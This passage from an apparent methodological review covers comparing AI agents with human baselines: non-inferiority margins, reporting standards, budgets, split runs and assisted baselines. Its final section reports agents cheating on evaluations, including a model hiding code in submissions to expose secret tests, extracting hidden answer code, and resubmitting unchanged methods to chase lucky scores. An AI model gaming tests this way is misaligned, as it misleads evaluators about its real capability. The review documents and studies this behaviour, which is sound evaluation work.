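Failing to detect a difference is much weaker evidence, because a small enough study will rarely detect anything. The last row shows the interval the seven-task study would produce if both sides had the same average. With that interval, the agent could still be worse by 0.3. If the agent and people are equal, a study needs 38 tasks for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority at a margin of 0.2. Halving the margin to 0.1 quadruples the requirement to 151 tasks. At three human attempts per task, that would take 3,624 hours, compared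 with 2,529 hours for the human data on METR's whole 2025 suite.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested non-inferiority directly. Agents and people analysed two compiled programs without access to the source code, and a seven-point rubric measured how well they understood each one. The human reference for each program was the ten people out of 48 who scored the most points per unit of time. The non-inferiority margin was one point because each rubric item was worth one point and even strong participants sometimes missed an item.

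Three frontier models together averaged 5.07 on one program, compared with 5.50 for the reference people. The lower confidence limit for the difference was −0.92, so the group passed. On the other program, they averaged 5.20 compared with 6.70, with a lower limit of −2.21, and the group failed. The group averages don't show the large difference between models. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed on both programs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on neither.

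These tests account for uncertainty about people and runs but not about tasks, since each program is tested separately. The results apply to two programs that took the reference people an average of 47 and 75 minutes. They don't show how the same models would compare with people on other programs, let alone on research lasting days.

The limit of −0.92 also shows why an evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the results. With a margin of 0.9 points, the group would have failed on both programs, so anyone who chose the margin afterwards could justify either answer. *CoVeR* (2026), which compares a lower-budget AI agent with a full-budget version, fixed a margin of two percentage points before the main run and also reported results for 1 and 1.5 points. The results on one dataset were inconclusive at the 1-point margin, which the paper attributed to the size of the study instead of counting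 it as a loss for the lower-budget agent.

A margin fixed in advance can still be too small for the available data. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compared versions of an agent on 15 tasks with a margin of 0.10. Four of six variants failed because their confidence intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants of the same configuration moved the score by 0.133 in opposite directions. The researchers left the question open and estimated that answering it would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

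Trials of this kind are routine in medicine. One, described in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, well inside the trial's margin of eight points.

Evaluators can also base the margin on how much experts differ from one another. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) does this for software that detects seizures in newborns. The approach is appealing for research tasks because nobody knows what gap in a normalised score matters in practice. But it makes the test easier to pass when the baseline is poor, because more disagreement among the experts widens the margin. Evaluators would have to settle the rule in advance and publish the resulting margin.

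### What to report about a human baseline

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts, and think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It distinguishes minimum requirements from those for full credit:

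| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems such as poor motivation |
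| If there is no human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the AI's score | Details supporting the reason, and the strengths and weaknesses of the alternative |

McCaslin and colleagues accept two main reasons for having no human baseline: testing people may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or it may be uninformative because earlier models already far exceed experts. They recommend choosing the number of people with a power calculation, like the one above for detecting a difference of 0.2. Their example of a good report describes 15 fictional experts who average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Even a well-documented baseline can therefore be too imprecise to distinguish an AI's performance from that of experts when the gap is a few percentage points.

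The standard covers how well a baseline is reported, so a weak baseline can meet it. Reports on long research tasks also need details that a benchmark of short questions doesn't. Readers can't check the standard error without the number of human attempts at each task and the number of tasks each person attempted. They also need to know how many attempts failed and why, and which completion times are estimates.

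In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, which include stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. One way to state this is to fix a margin in advance.

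The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model was ahead of experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. They note that one comparison is uneven, because the experts had to identify every correct answer on a virology test while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the single-answer version of that test and 44% when it had to identify every correct answer.

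The review covers three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed and chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. The reviewers, who had helped to write the standard, sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They say that others could reasonably judge some criteria differently.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey a year later, also found poor reporting. Of about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. The missing details were settings on the AI side, such as how the evaluators prompted the model, which are much easier to record than the qualifications and working conditions of human baseliners.

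## When do people and AI agents work under equal conditions?

Giving a person and an agent eight hours each on a task doesn't put them under equal conditions. METR gives several reasons why agents usually finish faster. Agents write code more quickly, often produce a program in one go, and have less to look up. People need time to read the instructions and to rest. An agent can run day and night, which gives it more than four times a person's working hours in a month. An evaluator can also run many copies of an agent at once.

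### Hours, money and computing power

Clock time is the easiest limit to match between people and agents, but how much work an agent does in an hour depends on how fast the provider runs the model. This is one reason METR doesn't report how long its agents take. METR limits each run by both time and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), then checks whether the agent had enough tokens. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can build other agents for businesses. It reran some attempts with more time because the model had been slow to respond.

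Giving people and agents equal budgets allows very different numbers of attempts. On Li and colleagues' tasks, which had time limits of 2 to 12 hours, an average run cost $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $16.50 with GPT-5.5. Eight hours of a METR baseliner's time costs $400 to $800 before bonuses, which would pay for four to eight runs of Opus or 24 to 48 runs of GPT-5.5. The same money would probably pay for more runs than this, because these run costs ignore providers' discounts on repeated input.

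The choice of budget can reverse the ranking of two agents. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 per run and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663, but the best of three GPT-5.5 runs averaged 0.772. Three GPT-5.5 runs cost about $50, little more than half the price of one Opus 4.7 run, so GPT-5.5 is the better choice for anyone who can score the results and keep the best one.

A comparison that gives people and AI agents the same budget also goes out of date when prices change. If a provider halves its price, the same model gets twice as many runs and may outperform people without having improved.

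Computing power is a useful budget when people and agents need the same scarce equipment, such as a single graphics processor for training models. But it doesn't account for thinking. A person can plan for an hour without using the processor, and the agent's planning runs on other machines that the evaluator may not count.

The right way to match conditions for people and AI agents depends on the decision the comparison will inform. A team with a deadline cares about clock time, and a team with a fixed budget cares about money. An evaluator who doesn't know how readers will use the result can report scores at several budgets.

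### One long run or eight short ones

An agent can use eight hours for one eight-hour run or eight one-hour runs. In this invented example, a person starts slowly but gains 0.2 in normalised score each time the hours double. The agent's score starts much higher but soon levels off. The scores of its one-hour runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Total hours | One person | One long agent run | Best of several one-hour agent runs |
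|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

At eight hours, the person beats the agent's single long run but loses to the best of its eight short runs. The person overtakes the long run somewhere between 4 and 8 hours, and the best of the short runs between 8 and 16. If eight copies of the agent make one-hour runs throughout an eight-hour day, the best of those 64 runs scores 0.87 on average. The person would need about 20 hours to match that.

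Splitting T hours into k equal runs raises the expected score when

c × σ > S(T) − S(T/k)

Here S is the average score after a given number of hours, σ is the standard deviation of the short runs, and c is the expected best of k draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.42 for eight draws. The left side is the gain from choosing among several runs, and the right side is the loss from making each run shorter. For this agent the gain is 0.28 and the loss is 0.10. If its score instead rose by 0.1 with every doubling of hours, the loss would be 0.30, and one long run would be slightly better.

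Splitting the time makes little sense for the person, who would lose 0.60. If eight people worked an hour each, they would also each have to read the instructions.

An evaluator should use practice tasks to choose how to split the agent's time. If the evaluator instead tries both ways of splitting it on the real tasks and reports the better result, the agent benefits from a choice that the baseliners never had.

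If no score is available until after the evaluation, a user has to pick one of the short runs blindly and gets 0.40 on average, less than from one long run. With an imperfect score available during the work, the expected result is

0.40 + 0.28 × r

where r is the correlation between that score and the final one. The correlation has to be above 0.35 for the short runs to beat the long run, and about 0.70 for them to match the person. Counting the best run is fair only if the agent or its user could have chosen it with information available at the time. Baseliners should have the same information, since they can also keep their best version.

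Agents often can't produce a reliable score themselves. In AppSci-Bench, they could write their own tests to guide improvements. Of 132 builds (attempts to build an agent), 86 reached a nearly perfect score on their own tests, which typically had only seven or eight cases. Agents can't use such tests to pick the best of several versions, because most versions pass every case. Srivastava and colleagues also examined 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 that had not reached a nearly perfect score at the first test. The score on the agent's own tests rose by 16.9 points on average, but the score on the benchmark's hidden tests rose by only 3.2.

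### Do current agents still level off?

The invented agent behaves like o1 on PaperBench, where o1's score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The 2026 evidence is mixed, and much of the difference between results seems to depend on whether the agent keeps working and has a useful score to improve.

Li and colleagues' tasks provide scores during the work. Their measure, "later headroom capture", appears to be the share of the remaining possible improvement that a model achieved later in its run. Three models that averaged more than ten scored rounds of changes captured 47% to 53%. Three that averaged about five captured 29% to 34%, and one that averaged between two and three captured 17%. A flat score can therefore mean that an agent has stopped trying new versions, although seven models are too few to establish why their results differ.

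The AppSci-Bench agents also stopped early. In the benchmark's own software they had up to three hours, but the median build took 47 minutes with Claude Opus 5, 13 with Opus 4.8 and 10 with GPT-5.5. An agent has little reason to keep working if it gives its first version full marks. Adding instructions and tools for testing and improvement had no detectable effect on the three models' final scores, but the confidence intervals were wide enough that a moderate gain or loss is still possible.

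With an outside evaluator, agents can make progress for much longer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran teams of agents for up to 48 hours on ten problems, and the best score so far kept rising on all ten. A best score so far can't fall, and lucky results push it up. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed scores, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the models also did better in a separate behavioural audit as their benchmark scores improved.

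### Comparing agents with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also compared their agents with people, under very unequal conditions. The task was to train a language model out of an unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs, without harming its general abilities. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem and shared their results and code. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again.

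The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance a method closes. It is a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method must improve all of them to score above zero. A method also gets zero if it significantly reduces the model's general abilities.

The human reference came from 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for at least one year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the unwanted behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and trained a model with each one three times, using different random seeds. The 28 researchers could not revise their ideas in response to the results.

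The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three problems, no human idea both preserved general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average. Five agents worked at once, so this equals 43 agent-hours, not counting an earlier phase in which other agents reviewed the literature.

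The paper's averages give approximate budgets for each problem:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for each worker | 8 hours | 48 hours |
| Total working time, at most | 34 hours | 240 hours |
| Cost of that time, at most | $5,100 | $960 |
| Methods scored | 4 | 150 |
| Graphics-processor time for training | 6 hours | 75 hours |

The costs use the paper's rates of $150 an hour for a researcher and roughly $4 an hour for an agent's model calls. They exclude graphics processors, which would add $225 to the agents' cost at an assumed $3 an hour. The agents had seven times as much working time and about 35 times as many scored methods, but the people cost several times as much. One could therefore argue that the people had the advantage if resources are measured in money, but that the agents had it if they are measured in hours or experiments.

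The people could not iterate, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also say the agents' result is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Anthropic takes the same view in its announcement and describes the study more as evidence for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that researchers at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

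The result shows that a team of agents with continual feedback can find better methods than experienced people propose without feedback, but it doesn't show who would do better if both had the same feedback. An evaluator could test that by giving people the scoring system and several days, or by comparing the people's ideas with each agent's first method. The second test would take much less effort because it would require no new human work.

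In another experiment with closely matched conditions, the researchers gave 30 new agent runs one human idea each as a starting point and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed similarly. This is better evidence that the agents didn't need these particular ideas, although both groups had read the same survey of published human research.

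Another part of the study used a stronger human reference. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Anthropic's training had many aims besides these ten behaviours, and the paper doesn't report how many hours people spent on it, so the conditions weren't equal here either.

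Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar arrangement, meant to test whether Claude can speed up research on supervising AI systems smarter than people. According to The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with a shared forum and access to an evaluation server outperformed a human team, but the results vanished in production. A method chosen for its score on one test may do much worse elsewhere, so it is safer to compare people and agents on a test that neither side used to choose its best work.

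### Baseliners with AI assistants

Researchers increasingly need to report which AI tools people used when setting human baselines. Even the 2025 task suite of Kwa and colleagues mixes two kinds of baseline, because people had AI tools for RE-Bench, while METR excluded HCAST attempts that used forbidden AI tools. An agent's time horizon on the whole suite therefore reflects comparisons with both people who had AI help and people who did not.

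The 28 researchers worked under an intermediate rule. They could use AI to find papers and write up an idea, but the idea had to be their own. In principle, this rule separates human ideas from clerical work reasonably well, but it is hard to enforce when the assistant that does the clerical work can also suggest ideas.

AppSci-Bench let people use a powerful assistant throughout. In each of its seven tasks, the participant questions a simulated business user, explores a company's data and builds an agent to do a job, such as checking invoices or answering bank customers. The benchmark then tests that agent on new cases. Two people attempted each task separately, with a soft limit of four hours. None of them had written the task they attempted. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared them with the average of three successful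 builds by an agent that also ran on Opus 4.8:

| Task | Two people with AI | Average of the two | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer calls | 0.46, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
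| Banking support | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

People averaged 0.58 over the seven tasks and the agent averaged 0.54. The textbook small-sample formula gives a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.18 for that difference, so the study doesn't show whether people or the agent are better at tasks of this kind. Two people on the same task differed by 0.16 on average, four times the gap between people and the agent. The better of the two people beat the agent on six of the seven tasks, but that compares the higher of two human scores with the agent's average.

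The reference is still informative because both sides used Opus 4.8, so it estimates how much a person adds to the model. An employer needs to know this before letting the model work alone. The largest visible difference was in asking questions. People obtained 83% of the requirements that the simulated user knew but had not volunteered, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone. People kept asking questions as they worked, while the agent mostly asked its questions before building.

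Some of the human lead may have come from better software. People used Claude Code, but the agent in the comparison used the benchmark's own program. On compliance review, Opus 4.8 reached 0.53 in Claude Code without a person, close to the people's average of 0.54. The 0.53 is on a stricter measure, the lowest score among three builds on each test case. The agent in Claude Code also used about three times as many tokens, so this comparison doesn't hold computing power equal.

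Comparing people only with an agent's successful builds would favour an agent that often delivers nothing. This bias probably mattered little here, because all 42 Opus 4.8 builds in the benchmark's own software produced something the evaluators could test.

The AppSci-Bench reference can't show how Opus 4.8 compares with an unassisted person, because its participants used the model. Without Opus 4.8, they might have scored much lower or worked more slowly. An evaluator needs to test people alone, people with the assistant, and the assistant alone on the same tasks to separate these effects.

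An assisted baseline also changes whenever the assistant does. If next year's agent beats these participants, who used Opus 4.8, people using the new model might still do better than the agent. An unassisted baseline is easier to compare across years, but it becomes less relevant to workplaces where everyone uses AI. Evaluators who can run only one should choose based on the claim they want to make, and record the exact model and tool that people had.

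### Successes that break the rules

An AI agent can reach the success threshold without doing the task. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. On some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

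The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

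Each way of scoring cheating makes a different assumption and can produce a different success rate. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, with two honest successes, three honest failures and three cheating attempts. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 63% if it counts as success and 40% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. Counting cheating as failure is right if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent completes tasks within the rules, but it may underestimate what the agent could do if it had no opportunity to cheat.

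An evaluator who discards the attempts in which an agent cheated assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is unlikely if agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve. In GPT-5.6 Sol's case, discarding left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which helps to explain why the interval is so wide. Where possible, it would be better to fix the fault in the task and run the agent again. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might reduce cheating.

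People and agents need the same screening for shortcuts, with the same consequences. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious agent runs, and several people review the flagged runs. It has screen and audio recordings of baseliners. If reviewers overlook a shortcut that a baseliner took, the task's measured human time will probably be too short, and so will agents' time horizons.

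Even if evaluators detect every rule violation, they may treat violations by people and agents differently. Suppose people and an agent each make ten attempts, with four honest successes, four honest failures and two rule violations. If the evaluator discards the people's violations but counts the agent's as failures, the people's success rate is 50% (four of eight) and the agent's is 40% (four of ten). METR's task lengths avoid this problem because they use only successful human attempts, but a direct comparison of success rates would not.

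Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 agent attempts and found cheating in 39, none of which supplied a reported best method. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The 28 researchers could not do this because other people ran their ideas. Removing the repeated submissions makes the comparison fairer, but the agents still had about 150 chances to get a lucky score with a different method.
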